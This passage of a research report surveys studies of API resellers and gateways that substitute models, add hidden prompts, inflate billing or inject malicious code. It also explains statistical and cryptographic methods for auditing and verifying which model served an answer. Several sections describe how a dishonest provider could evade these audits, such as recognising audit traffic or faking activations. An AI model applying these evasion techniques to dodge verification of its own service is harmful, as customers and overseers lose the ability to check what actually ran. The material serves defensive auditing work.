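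The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Of the nine resellers that had failed the first test, six failed again and three passed. Two other resellers failed for the first time. Most of the failures that disappeared had been small differences near the threshold. One new failure looks more like a real change. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, a reseller's "Astra" sometimes answered that it had not been awarded yet and sometimes answered correctly. This suggests that an older model was handling some of the requests, although an added instruction with the wrong date might have a similar effect.

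Long hidden system prompts, rather than substituted models, could explain the six persistent failures. Five of these resellers reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, which such a prompt would account for. One request that counted as 36 tokens at OpenAI counted as about 4,400 at three of the resellers. A hidden prompt could also lower the scores. In an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusals. Wu and colleagues therefore don't claim to have identified any substitute.

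Their test can also miss substitution. When they simulated a reseller that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged only 4% of the samples. Some of the 11 resellers that passed the first round may therefore mix in a related model.

### Billing and tampering

A service can run the right model and still overcharge for it. One gateway in the GateScope study charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than its published prices and its own token counts implied. It was probably serving the models it advertised, since the classifier recognized 90% of its GPT-4o answers and 92% of its GPT-5 answers. The gateway with the 13% score for GPT-5, by contrast, billed correctly for GPT-4o. An audit that checked only the bill or only the model would have passed one of these two gateways.

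Wu and colleagues could compare bills with account balances at six resellers. All six charged exactly the right amount for the tokens they reported, but one was among the resellers that reported thousands of extra tokens, so its customers paid for those too. The researchers could not tell whether the extra text existed or the reseller had inflated the count.

The largest survey of intermediaries concerns tampering and theft. Liu and colleagues examined 428 paid and free routers, which pass requests on to models as gateways do. They found most of the routers through Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine routers injected malicious code, and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). These figures don't measure how many routers served the wrong model.

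Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless requests for code and setup instructions. This is consistent with the larger survey, because if nine in 428 services inject code, a random group of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including none that do. Some attacks may also begin only when a model has access to tools or passwords, which these requests did not provide.

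### Difference or substitution?

The table puts the results side by side.

| Study | Sample | Main result | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama audit | 31 endpoints, nine providers | 11 differed from Meta's weights | Difference |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 189 endpoints, ten providers | 37 suspected changes | Difference over time |
| Zhang and colleagues, IRIS | 15 pairs of providers | 14 pairs distinguishable | Difference between hosts |
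| *Token Arena* | 19 gpt-oss-120b endpoints | Six clearly differed from the reference | Difference, disclosed by the providers |
| Artificial Analysis | Hosts of gpt-oss-120b | Azure scored 80%, the best hosts 93% | Difference, caused by old software |
| Zhang and colleagues, shadow APIs | 24 endpoints, three services | 11 matched the wrong model | Substitution in some cases |
| Lin and colleagues | Ten gateways | Three had under half of their "GPT-5" answers recognized | Probable substitution, substitute not named |
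| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers | Nine flagged, six of them again on retest | Difference, possibly substitution |
| Liu and colleagues | 428 routers | Nine injected code | Tampering |

Most evidence of substitution concerns intermediaries that resell closed models. At established hosts of open-weight models, these studies found many differences but no convincing case of a host serving a different model from the one it advertised. This may be partly because most audits of open-weight hosts used tests that cannot identify which model was substituted.

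### Why there is no market-wide rate

The percentages from these audits measure different things, so they can't be combined to estimate that about four in ten services are faulty. Gao and colleagues found that 35% of their endpoints differed from the published weights. In the shadow API study, a fingerprinting tool misidentified 46% of endpoints. Wu and colleagues found that 45% of their resellers had an unusual score on at least one of two models.

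None of the samples is random. The three shadow APIs were chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Wu and colleagues left out resellers that required cryptocurrency, a large deposit or a language other than English, and sent every request from the United States. They also looked for more low-priced services after their first batch contained only two. Services that are hard to find or pay for may well be worse than the ones in these studies, but nobody has shown this.

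Counting endpoints also overstates the sample size, because endpoints are not always independent. The 24 shadow endpoints belong to three services, so one dishonest operator could account for several failures. In the Llama audit, leaving out Perplexity alone would reduce the flagged share from 35% to 26%. Even separate companies may depend on the same supplier. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* reports that Ji and colleagues measured 39 reseller endpoints and found signs that some shared access to the same stored prompts upstream. If a supplier substitutes a model, all the resellers that buy from it will fail together.

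None of these studies weights its results by traffic, so they don't show what share of requests goes to the wrong model. One faulty endpoint at a large provider may affect far more people than ten at obscure resellers.

Audit results go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model, and seven gained or lost a flag in less than three weeks, some probably by chance. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

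## Does an audit still work if the provider cheats only some of the time?

Most of the tests described so far work best against an endpoint that serves the wrong model on every request. A provider that substitutes on only some requests is harder to catch, because most of the answers an auditor collects are genuine. Collecting more answers helps up to a point, but not if the provider recognizes the audit and serves the right model until it ends. The auditor's requests therefore also have to look like an ordinary customer's.

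### How the signal shrinks

Let ε be the share of requests that the substitute answers, so ε = 1 − p. The earlier mixture formula then becomes

Q = (1 − ε) P + ε R

where P is the genuine model's distribution of answers and R the substitute's. In the earlier example with the number 7, a substitute that handles only a fifth of the requests lowers the share of sevens from 60% to 58%, not to 50%. The 400-answer test then catches it about one time in eight, instead of 98% of the time.

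Model Equality Testing suffers more, because the MMD shrinks with the square of the share:

MMD(P, Q) = ε² · MMD(P, R)

At ε = 0.2, only 4% of the original value is left. In the fruit example, it would fall from 3.1 to about 0.12, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two 70B Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce. The test can also miss a substitute that differs more from the claimed model than an 8-bit version does. In *API-TAIL*, Mei and colleagues substituted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for Qwen3.8-27B on some requests. With 200 requests and a threshold that tolerated ordinary differences in settings, the MMD test had no power even when DeepSeek answered a quarter of the requests.

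### Counting untypical answers

An auditor can instead look for individual answers that the genuine model would rarely give. IRIS, the random-string method, counts a string as a "tell" if its classifier finds the advertised model an unlikely enough source. If a is the share of the genuine model's answers that are tells, and q is the share of the substitute's, the auditor should see tells at a rate of

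(1 − ε) a + ε q

Suppose 5% of the real model's answers contain a tell (a = 5%), 50% of the substitute's do (q = 50%), and the auditor collects 80 answers. An honest endpoint gives 4 tells on average, compared with 7.6 if the substitute handles 10% of requests and 14.8 if it handles 30%. An auditor who flags any endpoint with nine or more tells will flag about 2% of honest endpoints, 35% of those that substitute on 10% of requests, and 97% of those that substitute on 30%.

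Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they mixed real answers from 17 commercial models, again with 80 queries per audit:

| Share answered by the substitute | Mean power |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The mean false positive rate was 1.7%. Removing the substitute from the library of known models lowered the power only slightly, to 78% at a 30% share, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the substitute in advance.

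These averages leave out about a fifth of the model pairs, which the researchers had set aside as too hard to tell apart. If those pairs count as failures, the audit caught cheating at a 30% share at least 95% of the time in only about half of all pairs. The false positive rate was zero for the typical pair but 56% for the worst one. A stricter version of the test cut the average false positive rate to 0.65%, but the worst pair's rate was still 39%, and power at a 30% share fell from 85% to 78%.

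### How many queries an audit needs

There is a simple formula for the number of queries if the genuine model practically never produces a tell, so that a single one is enough to flag the endpoint. Each query produces a tell with probability εq, and the chance that m queries produce none is

(1 − εq)^m ≤ e^(−εqm)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, gives

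m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

With δ = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the auditor needs

- 20 queries if the substitute answers 30% of requests,
- 60 queries if it answers 10%,
- 600 queries if it answers 1%.

The difficulty is showing that the genuine model really does produce so few tells. In an audit of 60 queries, a false positive rate of 5% allows the genuine model no more than about one tell in 1,200 answers. To establish this with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 3,600 answers from the reference without a single tell. The audit itself is cheap, but the preparation is not. (The auditor can at least reuse the reference answers to test many endpoints that offer the same model.)

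If genuine answers also produce tells at a steady rate, the auditor must show that the endpoint produces them more often. The number of queries needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so if the provider cheats one third as often, the audit needs nine times as many queries. The 80-query audits in the table above were of this kind.

Sending more queries often helps a great deal. When the previous release of Qwen answered 10% of the requests through an outside provider, doubling the requests from 200 to 400 raised the power of *API-TAIL* from 33% to 62% on short answers and from 69% to 93% on long ones. But doubling made no difference on long answers from the developer's own platform, where the test had almost never detected the substitution. A longer audit doesn't help if the substitute's answers look no stranger than the genuine model's.

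*KBF* sends factual questions in groups of up to ten, and one model answers the whole group. Ten wrong answers in one group may therefore come from a single routing decision, so the test counts each group as one observation. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it detected substitution 95% of the time when the substitute handled as little as 15% of requests.

### Estimating the share

The number of tells also gives an estimate of how many requests went to the substitute. If f is the observed share of tells, rearranging the formula for their expected rate gives

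ε̂ = (f − a) / (q − a)

Suppose 12 of 80 answers are tells, so f is 15%. With a = 5% and q = 50%, the estimate is 0.10/0.45, or 22%. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 5% to 40% plausible. The method is accurate on average, but single audits vary. Zhang and colleagues tested it in three live audits, sending 30% of the requests to a known substitute themselves, and got estimates of 26%, 30% and 43%. That is accurate enough to distinguish occasional rerouting from wholesale substitution, but probably not to calculate a refund.

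If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, q is unknown too. Setting q to its maximum of 1 gives a cautious estimate, which in this example is 0.10/0.95, or about 11%. *KBF* instead calculates the share for each candidate substitute and reports the lowest and highest results. This range is only meaningful if the real substitute is among the candidates.

### Substitution that comes and goes

An audit estimates the share of substituted responses only for the requests the auditor sent, which may not be typical. Zhu and colleagues allow the probability of substitution to depend on the prompt and the customer's past requests, and *KBF* adds the account, the server load and the time of day. If a provider substitutes during one hour in ten, an auditor who sends every request in one randomly chosen hour has a 90% chance of missing it. Spreading the same requests over 20 random hours gives an 88%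 chance of including at least one hour when the provider substitutes.

Ventor-QTest measures average and occasional deviations separately. To measure the average deviation, Wu and colleagues sent 12 fixed prompts 50 times each to seven services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash and requested one token each time. This cost about a third of a cent per service. DeepSeek's own service passed and the other six failed, though one of the six disclosed that it used 8-bit numbers.

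To look for occasional deviations, the researchers made 20 separate runs, each with a newly generated prompt and a long answer. They used the official API to score 500 positions in each answer, then calculated how far the average surprisal was from what the genuine model would produce. The host StreamLake had the smallest median deviation of the seven services (0.0041, against 0.0055 for DeepSeek itself), but its 95th percentile was 0.048, about twice DeepSeek's 0.025. A host that occasionally cheats would produce this pattern, but chance might too, because the 95th percentile of 20 runs depends almost entirely on the two highest values.

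### Audits that the provider can recognize

Passing a well-known test is weak evidence of honest service, because a provider can treat the test's fixed questions differently from other requests or imitate the right answers. Keeping the questions secret helps only for a while, since they can leak and the provider sees them every time the auditor uses them.

Auditors can use fresh questions instead. *KBF* generates new ones for each version of the reference model, and the auditor can do this privately. Ventor-QTest puts a new random value into each long prompt, which stops the provider from preparing an answer in advance. But as Wu and colleagues point out, the provider can still read the prompt when it arrives and may recognize the type of task, so a new question in a familiar format does little to hide the audit.

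Audit questions are therefore better if they also resemble ordinary traffic. Requests for random digits are cheap and informative, but few customers send 80 of them. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* use ordinary prompts instead, which doesn't seem to reduce power much when the model is open-weight. When a substitute answered 10% of 100 ordinary requests, *API-TAIL* had a median power of about 88% across 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. IRIS averaged 30% at the same share with 80 random strings. This comparison is rough because the two tests were run on different models and *API-TAIL* has the advantage of a local copy of the model. For closed models, the factual questions in *KBF* probably resemble ordinary traffic more than requests for random digits do.

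However good the test questions are, a provider that recognizes an auditor's account can serve it the advertised model while cheating other customers. An auditor should therefore open several ordinary accounts, pay the normal price, and spread the requests across those accounts and different times of day. Tests run on an endpoint or free credit that the provider supplies for testing show only how the provider treats testers.

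### What mystery shoppers have found

Medicine inspectors face a similar problem, because a shopkeeper who knows that a customer is collecting samples for testing can hide the bad stock. Researchers therefore often send mystery shoppers who pose as patients or relatives. In *On paper; in practice*, a study of medicines in Indonesia, mystery shoppers bought 1,003 samples. Two shoppers visited each retail outlet on different days, one asking for a better-quality version of the medicine and the other for a more affordable one.

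Two studies of malaria medicines compared covert with open buying. For *Quality of Artemisinin-Based Combination Formulations for Malaria Treatment* (2015), Kaur, Allan and colleagues bought medicines both ways from the same 98 outlets in Enugu, Nigeria. In the open survey, they told sellers why they were buying and asked for consent.

| | Mystery shoppers | Open buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 720 | 721 |
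| Acceptable quality | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| Substandard | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Degraded | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Falsified | 1.3% | 0.7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The mystery shoppers found nine falsified samples and the open buyers five, too few to rule out that open buying misses half of the fakes. But covert buying clearly made no large difference to the overall results.

*Quality of Antimalarials at the Epicenter of Antimalarial Drug Resistance* (Yeung, Lawford and colleagues, 2015) also found almost the same share of poor-quality medicine in samples from mystery shoppers (30.4% of 79) and open surveyors (31.6% of 212) in Cambodia. But the mystery shoppers more often got tablets containing only an artemisinin drug, which Cambodia had banned because their use encourages resistance. These made up 22% of the mystery shoppers' samples (17 of 79) and 6% of the surveyors' (12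 of 212). The researchers suggest that sellers knew about the ban and feared being reported. Part of the gap may also be due to the mystery shoppers' instructions to press for the banned tablets if the seller didn't offer them.

The two studies suggest that keeping an audit secret matters most when the seller knows which goods to hide. A shopkeeper often can't tell that a tablet has too little of the active ingredient, but can easily recognize a banned product. A provider that deliberately substitutes a model knows what to hide, like a shopkeeper selling a banned product, and its software can choose which model to serve for each request. A provider that loaded the wrong file by mistake isn't trying to hide anything, so an open audit would find the error as well as a secret one.

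### Checking requests after the fact

A customer can avoid having to disguise audit requests by testing answers it has already received. It saves its prompts, settings and answers, later picks some at random, and scores them on a trusted copy of the model. The provider had no reason to treat these requests as an audit, because they were ordinary requests when they arrived. The results also estimate how often the provider cheats on the customer's own traffic, which is what the customer cares about most.

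The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both suit this purpose because they need only one answer per prompt. The answers are already paid for, so the only extra cost is local computing. Mei and colleagues tried *API-TAIL* on public conversations, code and mathematics in English and Chinese, so a company with very different traffic, such as long legal documents, should recalibrate the test.

This approach needs a reference that can score an existing answer, which usually means an open-weight model. The customer must also be allowed to store the conversations, which may contain personal data. Ventor-QTest also scores answers after they arrive, but only answers to its own prompts, so it doesn't check a customer's past requests.

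### What a black-box audit cannot exclude

A clean audit gives an upper bound on the share of requests that the provider sends to a substitute model. If 60 answers contain no tells, and half of the substitute's answers would have contained one, the auditor can be 95% confident that the substitute handles less than 10% of such requests. Substituting on a tenth of requests saves the provider at most a tenth of its computing cost. The bound is weaker when the substitute is harder to detect. If only one in ten of its answers would have contained a tell, the auditor can rule out only shares above 50%.

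The ceiling applies only to the kinds of requests, accounts and times that the auditor sampled. A test of short English chats provides little evidence about requests that involve long documents, images or tool use. An audit also can't rule out a substitute whose answers to the test prompts are practically indistinguishable from the genuine model's, though customers with similar prompts would have less reason to mind.

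No number of queries can expose a provider that recognizes every audit request and serves the genuine model each time, because the auditor sees the same answers an honest provider would give. Both *KBF* and Ventor-QTest state this limit. Checks of past requests make such perfect recognition much less plausible, but ruling it out requires evidence from inside the provider's systems, such as the hardware attestation that Cai and colleagues recommend.

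## What can a provider prove if it cooperates?

A cooperating provider can supply evidence from inside its own systems. The methods differ mainly in what the customer has to trust. Hardware attestation relies on the chip maker and adds fairly little overhead. Recomputation relies on a verifier who has a copy of the model. Cryptographic proofs rely almost entirely on mathematics, but producing one still takes far more computation than generating the answer.

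Several of these methods start from a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A provider that publishes the hash of its weights therefore commits to one file without revealing its contents.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run software in an enclave, an isolated environment that the machine's owner can't look into or alter, and can sign a statement about what is running there. Cai and colleagues describe how to build an inference service this way:

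1. The main processor starts an isolated virtual machine. The GPU opens an encrypted channel to it and protects its own memory in the same way.
2. While the machine boots, the processor hashes the core of the operating system, the first boot files and the start-up options. A program among the boot files then checks the rest of the disk, which holds the inference software.
3. The inference software hashes the weights and checks that a given model name always goes with the same hash.
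4. The software creates an encryption key that never leaves the machine, and the processor signs a report containing the hashes.
5. The client checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and uses the key to confirm that its connection ends inside the isolated machine.

The inference software has to be open source so outsiders can work out what it does and what its hash should be. The weights can stay secret, but then the customer can check only that their hash stays the same. With an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the expected hash.

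Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it fell by 15.4%. The first figure matters more to a busy provider, but a small model on one GPU is an easy case. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate measurement of about 20% on the same type of GPU.

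Attestation can detect any change to the weights file, however small, but the service depends on more than that file. Inference programs such as vLLM can load genuine 16-bit weights and quantize them on the spot. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) created some of its quantized test models this way. The hash of the weights would still be correct, so the client also has to check the start-up options. A gateway that decrypts the customer's request can still add a hidden prompt or send the request elsewhere. A provider can also run attested servers next to unattested ones, so the check has to cover every connection.

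The guarantee also depends on the security of the hardware. Security researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, for example by observing timing and other side effects or by tapping a machine's memory. Someone who extracts a signing key can sign a report that falsely states what software is running. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, Nvidia's white paper on the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the H100 protects against. This matters because the provider under suspicion usually houses the machine or chooses who does.

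### Recomputation by a verifier

A verifier with a copy of the model can check a provider's answer by feeding the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass. This processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again. *API-TAIL* and the rank-based test score answers in a similar way. A cooperating provider can make the comparison much more precise by sharing some details of its own computation.

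A provider can share activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. In TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, the provider sends a compressed record of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. The verifier recomputes them and checks that they match closely enough. Records of this kind typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization when it uses a single threshold for all models, but when they tuned the threshold to each model, TOPLOC could detect even an 8-bit key-value cache.

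Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by random projection. Both sides use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which turns a list of several thousand activations, a, into a much shorter list, Pa. The verifier does the same with its own activations, â, and calculates the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large d means the original activations were far apart too. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two output tokens, but needed up to 20 tokens to detect an 8-bit key-value cache on the noisiest of the three models. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

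Matching activations show that the provider ran the text through the genuine model, but not that the genuine model wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model and then run it through the genuine one to get the activations. This could save money if the substitute is cheap enough, even though the provider still has to run the genuine model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would save nothing, but by their own figures, processing a finished text is three to five times as fast as writing it.

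Their other method, Token-DiFR, checks how the provider chose each token. Many inference programs sample by adding random noise to the token scores and picking the highest total:

token = the i that maximizes z_i + T × g_i

As before, z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. The noise g_i is a random number that depends only on a seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token.

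Suppose the scores for "blue", "grey" and "clear" are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.20, 1.40 and 0.30. The totals are −0.31, 0.20 and −2.00, so the answer should contain "grey". If it contains "blue", the verifier records the gap between those two words' totals, which is 0.51. Rounding can flip a choice between two nearly equal totals, but it is very unlikely to cause a gap that large. The verifier caps extreme gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

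In tests on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens from honest setups matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The hardest changes to detect were a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a simulated bug that affected one token in 100. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic version of the test detected both when the verifier used the same setup as the provider, but missed both when it had to allow for different GPU types.

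The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its tokens were, on average, as surprising as the genuine model's. A test based on average surprisal then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the provider, but the provider must accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it samples. At temperature zero no seed is needed, so customers can run the test without the provider's help. However, a dishonest provider could then serve the genuine model only at temperature zero. The researchers have not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Like TOPLOC, it requires a verifier who has the weights and is allowed to read the conversation. It therefore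 suits open-weight models and developers checking their own servers, but not ordinary customers of closed models.

### Exact replay

All these comparisons tolerate some rounding noise, and a provider could hide a small deviation in it. If the verifier could reproduce the computation to the last bit, even a small deviation would be detectable. For a long time this seemed impractical because rounding varies with the batch size.

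A provider can now get around this problem in two ways. It can use special GPU programs, like those from Thinking Machines, whose results don't depend on batch size. Cankaya says these reduce throughput by about 20%, but notes that DeepSeek describes the overhead of its own version, built for V4, as minimal. Or the provider can keep its ordinary software and record the batch size, which takes one extra number for each pass through the model. If the verifier also knows the rest of the setup, it can repeat the computation exactly, so even one bit that differs means that the provider's description was false.

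The verifier may not even need the same GPUs as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia GPU types, and checked it on a full pass through Qwen3 4B. However, running a small model is much simpler than running a huge one across many GPUs. Exact replay also fails for the integer-quantized models whose results vary from run to run.

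### Random audits that keep the weights secret

If the weights are secret, the provider has to do the recomputation itself and prove that it did so honestly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called AFTUNE. The provider publishes a hash of the model, divides its layers into blocks, and sends the client hashes of the numbers that pass from one block to the next. The client later picks some blocks at random. An enclave on the provider's premises recomputes them and returns only whether the check passed, so the client never sees the weights. The enclave needs room for one block, not the whole model, and the main computation can run on ordinary GPUs. The researchers describe the overhead as modest.

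*IMMACULATE* checks a sample of whole answers. The provider commits to a full-precision model in advance, and with each answer it sends a commitment to the scores it used to choose the tokens. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and asks for a proof only after the answers have arrived, when the provider can no longer change them. The provider then reruns each request at full precision, using the tokens from the original answer, and proves how much the new probabilities differ from the original ones. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the served model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the full-precision model gives 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the distance is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10.

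For Llama-3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions when the provider served ordinary 16-bit weights, at 1.7% with 8-bit weights, and at 11% when Llama-3 8B answered instead. The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds a threshold at too many positions. Guo and colleagues chose thresholds that they expect to flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, but they estimated this rate from only a few thousand answers. Across four models, the test flagged 1% to 10% of answers from 8-bit versions. For the two models they tested with a smaller substitute, it flagged 42% to 99% of the substitute's answers.

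Even a 1% detection rate is useful if nearly every flag is correct. By the earlier formula for tells, 3,000 audits at that rate have about a 95% chance of catching a provider that serves 8-bit weights on a tenth of its requests.

Recording the scores lowers a provider's throughput by at most 1%, but producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer. Producing 3,000 proofs therefore takes as much computing time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. This is negligible for a service that handles billions of requests a day, but a host with a million requests a day would have to spread the audits over several weeks. Guo and colleagues' prototype runs the proof step in an Intel enclave, although they present the method as free of trusted hardware. A purely cryptographic proof would remove the need for the enclave but require more computation.

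*IMMACULATE* should also detect false token counts, including counts of hidden reasoning that customers pay for but never see. Guo and colleagues show this with a mathematical argument but have not tested it. A black-box audit cannot check such counts directly.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes sampling parts of the computation behind a single answer. The provider commits once to its weights, number formats and hidden prompts, then serves the model normally while recording each operation's inputs and outputs. When the answer is finished, the provider commits to this record. A hash that depends on the record then determines which operations the provider must prove correct to within rounding error.

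If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is (1 − σ)^k. A dishonest provider could keep altering its record until the samples missed every error, so the strictest version allows for 2^64 attempts. With σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at most 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41, or less than one in a trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups of operations, 315 in all.

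The default setting therefore lets a provider skip almost half the computation in each group. It should still catch a provider that replaces or quantizes the whole model, because that makes nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the share a provider can skip to 10% would take 2,073 samples and make the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

A newer version, which uses 153 samples and gives a weaker guarantee, took 570 seconds to prove an answer that the tiny Qwen3-0.6B model generated in 5.5 seconds. Recording the computation of a 4-billion-parameter model reduced throughput by 1% to 13%. Because proving is this slow, Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers, which could still roughly double the computing the provider has to do. The mathematical proof that the newer version keeps the weights secret is unfinished.

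### Zero-knowledge proofs

A full zero-knowledge proof covers the whole computation and can convince anyone that a committed model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Suppose a provider multiplies two tables of numbers, or matrices:

| A | B | Claimed product C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 4, 6 |
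| 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 10, 12 |

The client picks random numbers r, such as (1, 2), and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. Both sides give (16, 34). If the provider had claimed 11 instead of 10, the right side would be (16, 35), and the client would notice. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. Systems such as zkLLM use a more elaborate form of this idea and hide the matrices from the client.

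Such a proof detects any departure from the committed computation, including 8-bit quantization. But these proof systems work with whole numbers, while normal inference uses floating-point arithmetic. Song points out that the whole-number and floating-point versions of a model can produce different text, and an honest provider then can't prove the answer it gave. To avoid this, the provider would have to serve the whole-number version.

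Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2 13B. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. That estimate is probably far too high. *Sable* (2026), which introduces a newer proof system, gives zkLLM's speed as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. At that speed, zkLLM could prove about 2,000 tokens in 803 seconds.

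More recently, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens (341 times as long as running the model) and 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens (249 times as long). *Sable* takes 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, or 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token. Part of the improvement over zkLLM comes from a faster GPU, and Sable does not yet hide the weights.

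The largest model with a full proof is probably Llama 4 Maverick, at 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's FlashProve, a separate system from FlashProve-Next, generates proofs for it at 110 tokens per second on one H100, as Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. According to Song, this is relative to the time an efficient server takes to read the same text. Writing is slower than reading, so the overhead relative to writing an answer should be smaller. Song also notes that FlashProve proves a whole-number version of 4-bit weights, so a customer who had paid for 16-bit weights would get a proof for a different version of the model.

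Some proofs need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2 7B, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof in the same test. But the method relies on an experimental finding about how intermediate values differ between models, and each proof may have to disclose some of the weights.

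### The methods compared

The costs below are the provider's, and the deviations are the smallest ones that the tests or the design cover.

| Method | What the customer must trust | Smallest deviation caught | Cost | Can weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Chip maker and hardware | Any change to the weights file or measured software | 3–15% of throughput in one test, about 20% in another | Yes |
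| TOPLOC | Verifier with the weights | 8-bit key-value cache, with tuned thresholds | Typically 5–20 bytes per token | Not from the verifier |
| Activation-DiFR | Verifier with the weights | 8-bit key-value cache, within 20 tokens | 25–75% less data than TOPLOC | Not from the verifier |
| Token-DiFR | Verifier with the weights | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0, on matching hardware | No extra computing | Not from the verifier |
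| Exact replay | Verifier with the weights | One wrong bit | One number per pass, or special GPU programs | Not from the verifier |
| AFTUNE | Enclave on the provider's premises | Error beyond rounding in a sampled block | Described as modest | Yes |
| IMMACULATE | Enclave, in the prototype | 8-bit weights on a tenth of requests | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400–900 times the computing time for each audited answer | Yes |
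| FlashProve-Next | Cryptography | Half the computation in a group, by default | 1–13% of throughput, plus about 100 times the computing time for each proved answer | Yes, but the proof of secrecy is unfinished |
| zkLLM | Cryptography | Any change to the whole-number model | About 250–340 times the computing time | Yes |
| FlashProve | Cryptography | Any change to the whole-number model | 70–95 times the computing time | Yes, but not the architecture |

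For an open-weight model, the customer can do the verification without trusting anyone else. Token-DiFR is then a strong choice, because it adds almost no overhead for the provider and detects quantization that text-only tests often miss. For a closed model, attestation is the only method in the table with low enough overhead to cover every answer.

### Who uses these methods

Much of this work still consists of prototypes and published code. Karvonen and colleagues released a version of DiFR that works with vLLM, and used the temperature-zero test on several outside providers of Llama 3.1 8B. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published what they called an early sketch of a design for attested servers, in which a key server releases keys only to machines whose boot measurements match expected values. noze writes that the proof available in production today is the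 log, and that Amazon Bedrock, a large cloud service for AI models, leaves request logging off by default. The provider's own system writes such a log, so it is weak evidence if the provider is dishonest.

Anthropic released FlashProve's code in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model as one reason for the work. Proofs suit this problem because a reseller can pass on a developer's proof but can't forge one. If the proof covers both the request and the answer, the reseller can't secretly add a system prompt either. A customer of a shadow API could check that an answer came from Claude, but only if Anthropic issued proofs with its answers and the reseller passed them on.

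## What counts as the genuine model, and who keeps the reference?

Every test described so far compares an endpoint with a reference for the genuine model. Even a cryptographic proof shows only that an answer came from the weights the provider committed to, and somebody still has to confirm that those are the weights the customer paid for. If the reference is wrong, even a sound test will flag honest providers. Medicine testing has a well-established way of deciding what is genuine, food testing often lacks one, and AI models fall somewhere in between.

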